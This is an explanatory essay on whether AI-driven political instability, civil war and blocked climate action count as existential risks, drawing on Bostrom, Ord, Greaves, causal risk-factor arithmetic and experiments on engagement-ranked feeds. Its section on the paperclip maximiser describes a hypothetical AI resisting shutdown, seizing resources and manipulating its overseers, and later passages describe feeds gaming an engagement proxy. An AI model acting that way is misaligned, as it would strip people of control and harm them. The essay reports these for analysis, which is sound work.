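# Do AI-driven political instability, civil war and blocked climate action count as existential risks?

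## What an existential risk is, and what is claimed about AI's harm to society

An existential risk is a risk that humanity loses its long-term future, either by dying out or by ending up in a condition it can never leave. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually refers to a scenario in which a machine far more capable than people takes control and destroys them. Some writers group other dangers with this one. They worry that AI systems will inflame politics until a country slides into civil war, or will spread so much confusion and hostility that governments fail to act on climate change. They mostly mean recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user of a platform such as YouTube sees, usually with the aim of predicting or increasing engagement, such as clicks and viewing time.

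Others reply that a civil war or a hotter planet would be terrible but far smaller than the end of humanity. Those who want to include these harms answer that calling them smaller is speculation, since nobody can say today how far such a war would spread or whether a broken society would recover. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about the word "existential", whose technical meaning differs from its everyday one.

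### What makes a catastrophe existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which started the academic study of the subject, graded dangers by scope and intensity. Scope ranges from one person to a local group to everyone alive and their descendants. Intensity is either endurable, meaning people can recover from the harm or find ways to cope with it, or terminal, meaning it kills them or cripples them permanently. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and its bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's 2013 version, which Atoosa Kasirzadeh quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), adds that the extinction must be premature, which is sensible because humanity will eventually die out whatever it does.

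Toby Ord, also a philosopher, shortened the definition. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), he defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Existential risk is the chance that this happens. Humanity's potential, in his account, is the value of the best future it could realistically reach, and an existential catastrophe puts nearly all of that value permanently out of reach. His 2020 book of the same name lists three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, which leaves a world without humans; unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The wide sense is also used outside philosophy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of ways AI could cause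 disaster, counts a permanent dystopia as existential.

A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may still recover. Ord mentioned one threshold in use, the death of at least a tenth of everyone alive in a single disaster, which would now mean more than 800 million people. The Black Death may have reached that threshold. It killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and perhaps one in ten worldwide, but civilisation did not collapse.

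A war could kill hundreds of millions and still fall outside the definition of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's examples of events outside the definition are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. He calls both "extremely horrible" but classes them as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. He excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan for the same reason. A war would meet the definition if humanity could not recover from it. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes an all-out nuclear war that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges.

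A tyranny can be an existential catastrophe even if it kills no one. Bostrom, using Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as his model, counts a world government as existential if it comes to power peacefully and surveillance technology then makes it impossible to overthrow. Such a regime could permanently keep humanity from reaching its potential, even if its subjects were happy. Ord also allows that an existential catastrophe might not harm the people alive at the time, though he thinks almost any realistic one would be terrible for them.

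Both cases turn on permanence, which nobody can observe when the event happens. Greaves points out that witnesses to a totalitarian takeover could not be certain whether it would last. If the definition depends on how things actually turn out, they could not be certain that they had lived through an existential catastrophe. She therefore considers a definition in terms of expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

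E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

Here V is the value of the future, E(V) is its expected value before C, and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. C must destroy a large fraction, α, of the expected value that extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α and would also accept 50.

Suppose, for illustration, that a good future is worth 1, a lost one is worth 0, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of losing its future. If a civil war in a nuclear-armed state raises that chance to 12 per cent, expected value falls from 0.90 to 0.88. The drop is about 2 per cent of the loss extinction would cause, so the war does not count as an existential catastrophe. If the war instead raised the chance to 60 per cent, expected value would fall to 0.40, a loss of about 56 per cent. The war would then count as an existential catastrophe with α at 50 per cent,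 but not at 90 per cent. It would still count if humanity later came through it unharmed.

Calling something an existential risk is a much weaker claim than calling it an existential catastrophe. For Bostrom, an existential risk needs only some subjective probability of the bad outcome, given what people know at the time. He counts the first atomic test because some feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, although physics turned out to rule this out. By that standard, most people would accept that AI-driven unrest carries some existential risk, since few would put the chance at exactly zero. The claim is informative only if it includes an estimate of the probability and an explanation of how unrest would lead to catastrophe.

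### The paperclip maximiser

The standard illustration of AI takeover is a thought experiment that Bostrom popularised in 2003. Someone builds a superintelligent machine and gives it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The goal is not hostile, but the machine can't make paperclips if people switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them, if necessary by killing them. It also needs materials and energy, and human bodies are one source of material. These steps are instrumental sub-goals, which the machine pursues only because they serve the final goal. Kasirzadeh traces the argument to two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence would not lead the machine to adopt a kinder one. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that self-preservation and acquiring resources help with almost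 every final goal, so the danger does not depend on paperclips. If the machine can also out-plan and manipulate the people who try to restrain it, they lose control permanently. Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, defends this reasoning on the grounds that it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny, though he grants that it lacks the certainty of a mathematical theorem.

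### Three readings of the claim

The claim that AI-driven civil war "counts as an existential risk" can mean three things. On the catastrophe reading, the war would itself be the catastrophe. On the risk-factor reading, the war would make some other catastrophe more likely. On the shared-cause reading, the war would come from the same fault in AI systems that could one day produce a takeover. The same three readings apply to blocked climate action. All of them require AI to make a real difference, so that politics would be calmer or climate policy further along without it, but their other requirements are quite different.

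Under the catastrophe reading, which is the strictest, the harm must reach all of humanity and be permanent. A civil war inside one country is too limited in scope, however savage it is; Bostrom classes even genocide as a local risk. To qualify, the war would have to lead to a permanent collapse of civilisation worldwide or a permanent global tyranny. Whether blocked climate action qualifies depends on how much warming the delay would allow. Bostrom listed moderate warming as endurable and runaway warming as existential, and Greaves gives the example of a change in climate so extreme that it permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

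In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and does not apply it to a series of events that only together amount to a disaster. That would exclude slow ruin by definition. Bostrom's scheme includes it, since one of his categories, the "whimper", covers an advanced civilisation that gradually but irrevocably loses what humans value. Ord's restriction looks hard to defend here, because if humanity's potential is permanently lost, it matters little how quickly that happened.

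On the risk-factor reading, a civil war can count even if it ends and the country rebuilds, provided that the fighting raised the odds of something final, such as a nuclear war or the reckless deployment of a dangerous AI system. The increase must be large enough to matter, and people must be able to foresee the link. Greaves shows why with an example in which someone helps a stranger across the road and, through events that nobody could have foreseen, a permanent tyranny follows a century later. She suggests that it would be a little strange to call the help an existential catastrophe, and more natural to call it a harmless act that happened to bring one about.

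There is no sharp line between being an existential catastrophe and causing one. Greaves notes that even in the clearest cases, including extinction, most of the loss lies in the long future that the event prevents rather than in the event itself. Under the expected-value definition, a harm that raises the risk of an existential catastrophe steeply enough is already one itself. The distinction is clearest when the harm raises that risk only modestly.

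On the shared-cause reading, a recommender system that maximises clicks and a machine that maximises paperclips both do damage because their makers gave them a goal that differs from what people actually want. For this reading to hold, that must be true of the recommender systems companies really run, and the fault must be of a kind that could grow into a takeover as systems become more capable. Even then, the reading would be about the type of harm and not its size, so it could hold even if the unrest that recommender systems stir up stayed mild. It could also fail even if AI did bring down civilisation, for instance if the cause was human propagandists whose tools did exactly what they asked.

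### Who takes which side

Among those who argue for inclusion, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, adopt the risk-factor reading. They hypothesise that already documented effects of AI can make known existential dangers more likely, even without human-level AI. They do not try to weigh this against the ways AI might reduce the same dangers. Kasirzadeh goes further, towards the catastrophe reading, and argues that many smaller disruptions could build up until society collapses for good. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, combines the two readings in a model where interacting harms "cause or constitute" an existential catastrophe. He claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. He also assumes that nothing like the paperclip maximiser gets built, so his argument does not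 depend on the shared-cause reading, and he says in a footnote that he does not discuss AI's effects on the climate.

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known statement in favour of separating existential risk from AI's harms to society. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers when a CNN interviewer asked him in May 2023 whether he wished he had done more to support earlier whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru. Google had dismissed Gebru, a researcher, in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalised groups. Hinton replied, according to the transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, that the whistleblowers' concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

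In this sentence, Hinton was making a comparison about the harms that Gebru and others had raised. He was not talking about civil war or the climate, though people have since read more into the sentence than it contains. Häggström quotes him as saying elsewhere that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently", even though he thinks the replacement of humans is a more serious threat. In the CNN interview, he also gave a practical reason for the distinction. He said it is very hard to stop bad actors or rogue nations from using AI to manipulate electorates or fight wars with robot soldiers, but China and the United States might manage to agree on preventing an AI takeover because it would be bad for every country, as a nuclear war would.

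Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee, called Hinton's remark "stunning" in a Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She said present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers, and she took the remark to mean that such harms are not existential *to him*. Bostrom uses the word differently. On his grid, a threat to the existence of particular people is a personal or local terminal risk, and he agrees that events which humanity as a whole survives can be terminal for individuals and persecuted groups. Whittaker can therefore be right about who bears the harm without the harm being existential in his sense. She also regards the takeover scenario as largely made up, and as a distraction from the few corporations that control the technology.

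Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, also object to putting existential risk at the centre, but on more technical grounds. They argue that a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely to cause human extinction, since AI depends on people for its power, chips and data centres, and that preventing this should not be a global priority. They do take the social harms seriously, writing that breakdowns of the social fabric and of democracy "may not be existential, but they are certainly bad enough". They are less sure about climate change, which they call a civilisational risk, "perhaps even existential".

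## How a harm can raise existential risk without being a catastrophe itself

The risk-factor reading is named after Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor", a state of affairs that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one. His main example is great-power war. Governments at war, or preparing for it, develop new weapons and stop cooperating on shared dangers. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview that great-power war was the background to the development of the atomic bomb, and friction between great powers to the nuclear escalation of the Cold War.

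### Ord's measure and his 2020 estimates

Ord explained how to measure a risk factor in an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *#72* of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He imagined a button that would rule out great-power war for the coming century. The amount by which existential risk would fall if someone pressed it is the contribution that the threat of war makes today. In symbols, for any factor F,

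contribution of F = P(X with F at its present level) − P(X with F at its minimum)

X now stands for any existential catastrophe, and P(X) for the probability of one within the century. The minimum for war is no chance of war. The minimum for something that comes in degrees, like mistrust between governments, is the lowest level it could reach.

Ord guessed that the button would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. He put the total at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is 1 in 60, far more than asteroids contribute. Yet he said that people who worry about existential risk tend to see asteroid research as part of their field, but not work to ease tensions between China and America. His measure lets anyone compare the two problems by how much each adds to existential risk.

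The 1 in 6 figure comes from Ord's 2020 book, which estimates risks over the following hundred years. He put the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, based on a 50 per cent chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. The climate figure mostly reflects doubt about whether the models are good enough, since Ord knew of no way that warming would plausibly destroy humanity.

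These estimates are one philosopher's judgements from 2020, and a lot has happened in AI since. Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, thought even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. MichaelA also could not tell whether "unaligned AI" meant only a takeover or included AI systems that do their jobs properly but destabilise nuclear strategy as a side effect. If it includes side effects, some of AI's harm to society is already part of the 1 in 10. The figure also allows for the work people will probably do to make AI safe, as McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, so it would be higher without that work. The estimates are still useful for comparing orders of magnitude, which is all Ord meant them for.

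Ord also treated climate change as a risk factor, and guessed that it contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point this way, possibly several times its direct risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it strains governments and relations between them, using up attention and goodwill needed to deal with other dangers. He suggested that this strain might raise the largest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by a tenth. On his own figures, that would add slightly more than one percentage point, just above the range he had given a few minutes earlier, though he said he was only sketching.

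He has also named job loss from AI as a possible risk factor. He told Fitch that if AI took over intellectual as well as physical work and left people little to do, governments might struggle to support citizens without wages, and opportunistic politicians might demand radical policies. Given the communist and totalitarian experiments of the twentieth century, he wondered what new ideologies could emerge.

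### How much of the risk is AI's

Civil wars are much older than AI, so not all the existential risk from civil war can be attributed to AI. Ord's button compares the present world with one that has no war. To measure AI's contribution, we have to compare the present world with one where war is as likely as it would be without AI's influence.

Suppose F either happens or doesn't, like a civil war in a nuclear-armed state. The chance of an existential catastrophe is then an average of two chances, one for a future with the war and one for a future without it, weighted by how likely the war is:

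P(X) = P(F) × P(X if F) + [1 − P(F)] × P(X if not F)

This rearranges to

P(X) = P(X if not F) + P(F) × [P(X if F) − P(X if not F)]

Now write the same line twice, once with the probability of war as AI has changed it and once with the probability it would otherwise have had. Subtract one from the other. The term P(X if not F) cancels, which leaves

AI's added risk through F = [P(F with AI's effect) − P(F without it)] × [P(X if F) − P(X if not F)]

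The existential risk that AI adds through war is AI's effect on the chance of war multiplied by the war's effect on the chance of an existential catastrophe. Statisticians call this an indirect effect, the part of a cause's influence that passes through an intermediate step. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the same product for any intermediate step that either happens or doesn't. *Causal organic indirect and direct effects* (2019) explains that the rule applies to differences in probability. If AI raises the chance of war by five percentage points, the existential risk added through war cannot exceed five points, even if the war made catastrophe certain.

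Both differences have to be causal. A century in which a nuclear-armed state falls into civil war would probably be dangerous even without the war, perhaps because the economic collapse or arms race that led to the war was itself dangerous. That danger does not belong in the calculation. Researchers can isolate a medicine's effect by giving it to some patients at random, but they can't do this with civil wars.

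The formula also counts only the risk that AI adds through F. If AI made wars deadlier as well as more frequent, for instance through autonomous weapons, that extra danger would need a separate calculation.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose AI raises the chance of a civil war in a nuclear-armed state from 10 to 15 per cent, and such a war raises the chance of an existential catastrophe from 16 to 20 per cent. By making war more likely, AI adds 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, to the total existential risk, which rises from 16.4 to 16.6 per cent. If the war raised the chance of catastrophe only from 16 to 16.1 per cent, the added risk would be 1 in 20,000.

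Multiplying average effects can misstate the added risk. Suppose the coming decades are equally likely to be tense or calm. In tense decades, AI raises the chance of war by ten percentage points and war raises existential risk by four, while in calm decades both effects are zero. The average effects are five points and two points, which multiply to an added risk of 0.1 percentage points. The correct figure is 0.2, because both effects are large at the same time. Ding's version of the rule avoids this error by calculating the product for each set of conditions before averaging. An estimate based on typical countries and wars could therefore be too low if AI inflames politics most where war would be most dangerous.

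### The war's effect matters most

The table varies both numbers. All of them are invented.

| AI's effect on the chance of war | War adds 0.1 points to existential risk | War adds 1 point | War adds 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 5 points | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 10 points | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 |

People disagree about AI's effect on the chance of war, and if it is zero, the whole product is zero. But researchers can study this effect by counting civil wars, which happen often enough, and by running experiments on what recommender systems do to their users. A sceptic might put the effect at one percentage point and someone more convinced at ten, and evidence could narrow that tenfold gap. There is no such record for the war's effect on existential risk, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened.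 One person could put that effect at 0.1 points and another at 4, a fortyfold gap, without either being obviously unreasonable. Most of the dispute over whether AI-driven unrest belongs with existential risks is about this second number.

Ord put the direct risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 points, so a civil war that doubled this risk and did nothing else would add only 0.1 points, the smallest figure in the table. To add four points, it would have to raise a larger risk, for example by increasing the risk from unaligned AI from 10 to 14 per cent. In the interview, Arden Koehler suggested that a risk factor may do most of its damage by increasing the largest risks, and Ord agreed. On his figures, the strongest argument for counting AI-driven unrest as a serious risk factor is that it would make people worse at preventing an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic. Someone who thinks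 nuclear war is much more likely to end civilisation for good than Ord did could get a large increase from nuclear war alone.

Even 1 in 500 would be only a fiftieth of Ord's figure for unaligned AI, but it would be twice his figure for nuclear war, which hardly anyone dismisses as too small. So the harm can be a risk factor and deserve serious effort even though AI takeover remains the much larger danger.

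Calling something an existential risk factor means very little if it raises the risk by only 1 in 100,000, since nearly everything affects existential risk a bit. Ord calls his own idea "a dangerous observation" for this reason. Better schooling, for example, would probably lower the risk, which would make it what he calls a security factor (the opposite of a risk factor). He worried that people would use the concept to justify general good works at the expense of neglected, specific dangers. Koehler added that it invites motivated reasoning, because people can decide that the causes they already like reduce existential risk.

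### Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's graph

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make the most explicit attempt to map the routes from present-day AI to existential catastrophe. They use a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one item to another means that a change in the first can cause a change in the second. The left side shows current and near-term AI, the middle shows the things that AI changes, and the right side shows the established sources of existential risk, including nuclear weapons, pandemics and biotechnology, environmental damage, and unaligned artificial general intelligence.

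Three of these are power relationships that AI affects. The first is between states, where fear of losing a technological race makes cooperation harder. The second is between states and corporations, because companies such as Google and Facebook have become rich and useful enough to resist regulation. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The third is between states and their citizens, which AI affects through surveillance. The graph also includes cybersecurity and social media. The social media item represents AI's effect on the information people receive.

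Some arrows lead directly from these items to a source of risk. Tension between states can make governments more willing to use nuclear or biological weapons, and an arms race can lead developers to skimp on safety when they build more capable AI. Surveillance can help a repressive regime last, perhaps permanently. Other arrows pass through a box of general risk factors, which are conditions that weaken humanity's response to any danger. These include poor political decision-making and the diversion of resources, as when governments spend money on an arms race that they might have spent on preventing pandemics.

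The graph connects recommender systems to existential risk through that box. Feeds and short posts may leave the public more divided and less well informed. More divided voters may elect representatives who refuse to compromise, which makes it harder for legislatures to pass laws on any serious danger. Arrows also run directly from social media to pandemics and to environmental risk, because the response to both depends on what ordinary people believe and do. Blocked climate action is therefore in the graph. The listed causal relations include great-power war but not civil war, so an argument that AI could lead to existential catastrophe through civil war would have to add that link and defend it.

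The graph lays out each step by which the AI of 2022 could raise existential risk, which is enough to answer anyone who thinks only a superintelligence could be relevant. But some steps have better evidence than others. The paper cites documented disinformation campaigns on Facebook but calls a cold war over AI "conceivable".

The graph's arrows don't show how large each effect is. The arrow for carbon emissions from training AI models looks like any other, but the example behind it is a single language model that produced 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a crude comparison by counting how many risks each item affects. By this count, tension between states matters most because it acts on five of their six sources of risk, and surveillance seems to matter less because it acts on only one. They call such conclusions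 "speculative at best", and the count is a poor guide because one arrow that leads to a permanent tyranny could matter more than five that each add almost nothing. The graph gives reasons to think that both differences in the formula could be above zero, but it doesn't give a value for either.

It also doesn't give the net effect, because it leaves out AI's benefits. The formula can include them, since the change AI makes to the chance of war can be negative. If recommender systems raised the chance by five percentage points and other uses of AI lowered it by three, the formula would multiply a net increase of two points. McAleese argues that a superintelligent AI whose goals matched humanity's could remove most other existential risks. But that depends on a technology far more advanced than recommender systems, and on getting its goals right, so it does not offset any harm that today's feeds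 may be doing.

### Looking past the last step

Lists of AI's dangers often leave out civil war, and *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) offers an explanation. Analysts usually sort the dangers into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. If that step is a militia firing rifles, analysts are unlikely to count the civil war as an AI risk, even if AI helped cause it.

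Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose also looking at structure, meaning the circumstances and incentives that shape people's decisions. According to a prominent but disputed account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables in 1914 meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set off the slide.

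AI could also make nuclear war more likely, even a war fought without AI systems. Deterrence works only if each side could still retaliate after a surprise attack. If AI made it easier to find an enemy's submarines and missile launchers, a government that feared losing its own might strike first in a crisis, even if it had wanted only to defend itself.

Recommender systems fit this description if they do inflame politics. A company that tunes its feed for engagement isn't trying to divide a country, and the software works as the company intended. If one company stopped, its users might move to a rival that hadn't, leaving politics much the same. Propagandists who exploit the same feed are misusing it, so a single riot could involve both structural causes and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, concludes that structure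 is a way of looking at any risk, not a separate class of risks. On that view, it makes sense to ask how much a particular risk would fall if companies or governments had different incentives, but not what percentage of AI risk is structural.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a different scheme from the study of natural disasters and define existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. A hazard is an outside threat, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness that the threat can exploit, such as buildings that collapse when the ground shakes. Exposure is the point of contact between the two, such as a city on a fault line. For human extinction, they describe the hazard as what kills us and the vulnerability as how we die.

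In this scheme AI's harm to society is mostly a vulnerability. Liu and colleagues give the example of a public that distrusts its government and media so deeply that people ignore instructions in an emergency. That distrust could determine how far a deadly virus spreads, even though it kills nobody by itself. They also suggest that automation, cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda could make people so anxious about technology that governments rush into bad regulation and countries stop cooperating. This would weaken the response to other dangers, such as synthetic biology and climate change.

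The multiplication signs show that reducing a weakness can help as much as removing a threat. They aren't meant for real arithmetic, because vulnerability has no unit. Liu and colleagues make an exception for hazards so extreme that no society could withstand them, such as a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable. A superintelligence trying to take control might be another. If it could overpower any society, a divided society would fare no worse than a united one once the superintelligence existed. Division would matter earlier, when people were deciding whether to build it and how carefully.

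### Why the shares do not add up

Adding up separate estimates of the risk from AI takeover, nuclear war and AI-driven instability would count some catastrophes more than once.

On Ord's figures, about 167 of 1,000 equally likely versions of the coming century end in existential catastrophe. A list of direct causes puts each of these under one heading, with 100 under unaligned AI. Great-power war is a risk factor in about 17 of the 167, meaning that they would not happen without the threat of it, but these 17 are already listed under their direct causes. If, to use an invented number, ten of them are futures in which rivalry led a government to rush out an unsafe AI system, those ten are among the 100 under unaligned AI, and adding the 17 to the 100 would count them twice.

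Risk factors also overlap. Some catastrophes might require both a great-power war and the strain of climate change, so removing either would prevent them. Estimates of how much each factor adds to existential risk then count the same catastrophes twice. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that once one factor had been removed, removing a second would reduce the risk by less than its separate estimate suggested.

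Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites worldwide estimates of the share of deaths from oesophageal cancer due to five causes: 39.1 per cent for smoking, 31.8 for alcohol, 19.0 for a diet low in fruit, 18.6 for high body mass and 7.3 for chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8 per cent, but the estimates can still be correct. If a man died because he both smoked and drank, his death counts towards both totals. The sum can also exceed 100 per cent when one cause works through another. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* gives the example of lack of exercise, which leads to heart disease partly by raising blood pressure. Similarly, if AI-driven instability led to catastrophe through nuclear war or a careless AI project, the catastrophe would count towards both the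 instability and the more direct cause.

This also answers an objection in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a talk to an effective altruism conference. The speaker doubts that anyone can separate direct risks from indirect ones. Suppose a pandemic spreads along trade routes, governments cut transport to contain it, and the cuts combine with a changed climate to cause famine and collapse. Ord's measure doesn't require us to decide which of these was the direct risk. It measures how much safer the world would be without the pandemic and, separately, without the climate change, and both amounts can be large.

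The measure needs a clear account of how the factor would be removed. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that the share of disease due to obesity or any other cause has no clear meaning until someone names the intervention that would remove the cause, and that better data or statistics will not fix this. Real ways of reducing AI-driven unrest would have side effects, unlike Ord's imaginary button. A law requiring platforms to show posts in chronological order might calm politics a little and have no other notable effect. A government that took control of everything its citizens read might prevent a civil war more reliably, but it would also make a permanent tyranny more likely.

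## Whether engagement algorithms and the paperclip maximiser fail for the same reason

On the shared-cause reading, a divisive news feed and a lethal paperclip machine result from the same mistake. A designer wants something that is hard to measure, such as satisfied users, and builds software that maximises an easily measured stand-in (a proxy), such as clicks. At first clicks and satisfaction rise together, since people often click on things they like. But outrage also brings clicks, and software that learns from results will exploit this. As the software pushes harder for clicks, they become a worse measure of satisfaction, and people who never used the product can suffer some of the harm.

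A toy model with invented numbers shows why the strength of the push matters. Suppose a feed can gain clicks by choosing posts that are more useful or more provocative, and that the two contribute equally. If the software raises clicks by s points, usefulness and provocation each go up by s/2. Suppose also that the harm to society is half the square of the rise in provocation, so that a little does hardly any harm and a lot does a great deal. The net benefit is

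s/2 − ½ × (s/2)²

At s = 2 this comes to 0.5, its maximum. It falls to zero at s = 4 and to −1.5 at s = 6, although clicks rise throughout. The goal is equally wrong at s = 2 and s = 6, but it does more harm than good only when the software pursues it hard enough.

Vendrov and Nixon apply the argument to real products in an essay posted on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. They describe the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix and Twitter as systems that thousands of engineers tune for clicks, time spent and daily users, which are only weakly related to what users care about. They list political radicalisation among the side effects. In October 2021 they added a note acknowledging that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument did not depend much on it. They argue that making a feed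 serve its users raises two research problems that people trying to make artificial general intelligence safe also face. Engineers would have to learn what people value from sparse and uneven feedback, and keep the system working while propagandists try to exploit it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has popularised a more worrying version. Software can get more clicks by finding posts that suit a user, but also by changing the user so that their clicks are easier to predict. If people with extreme views are more predictable, the software may push users towards extremes even if nobody intended it to. A feed that did this would be more like the paperclip maximiser, which also reshapes the world to suit its goal.

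One argument links YouTube's recommendations to nuclear war. The software learns that viewers who click on conspiracy theories tend to stay longer, so it recommends more of them. Some of the videos make people angry or radical, their anger adds to international tension, and tension makes nuclear war more likely. Someone could accept every step and still think the increase in risk is small. Only the first step, from the goal of engagement to the choice of videos, resembles the paperclip maximiser. The later steps are a risk-factor argument, which would be just as strong if human editors had picked the videos.

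### Does ranking by engagement divide people?

The argument applies to real feeds only if engagement is a poor proxy for what users want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

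The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) Engagement was a tolerable proxy for what users wanted overall, but a poor one for political tweets. Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the others overall (by 0.06), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18).

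The case against YouTube is weaker. Critics often blamed its recommendations for leading viewers to extreme channels, but Milli and colleagues point to later research in which viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites. Many of them may therefore have simply wanted the videos.

A feed that shows people more hostile posts may not change their attitudes. The largest tests of this took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election, when their owner, Meta, worked with outside academics. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' usual ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. The samples were 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Over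 three months, users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their affective polarisation, meaning how much more they dislike the other party than their own, did not change significantly.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become hostile because they hear only from their own side. In a sample of 23,377 Facebook users, the researchers reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources in a treatment group's feeds from 54 to 36 per cent for three months. None of eight political attitudes changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to a summary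 by Scimex, a science news service, users saw less than half as much political news and knew less about current events, but their polarisation did not change significantly.

These results are evidence against the idea that a change of ranking would quickly calm an angry country, but they provide less evidence about how the country became angry. In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham argues that the experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to American polarisation. Changing Facebook's ranking for six weeks had an effect of less than 0.03 standard deviations, while polarisation nationwide has grown by 1.1. An experiment lasting weeks can't show whether an effect that size would fade or would accumulate over years and spread from user to user. Cunningham nevertheless sees other reasons to doubt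 that social media has contributed substantially.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024, without the platform's help. A language model identified political posts that combined several kinds of partisan hostility or anti-democratic opinion. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer of the posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility,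 but they measured the shifts only a day after the experiment ended.

This is good evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile. It is less clear whether engagement ranking is responsible for those posts. In the same data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement might therefore promote hostility mainly by promoting politics. The Twitter audit is some evidence against this, because the ranked political tweets were angrier than the chronological ones, but the two teams defined hostility differently and worked more than a year apart.

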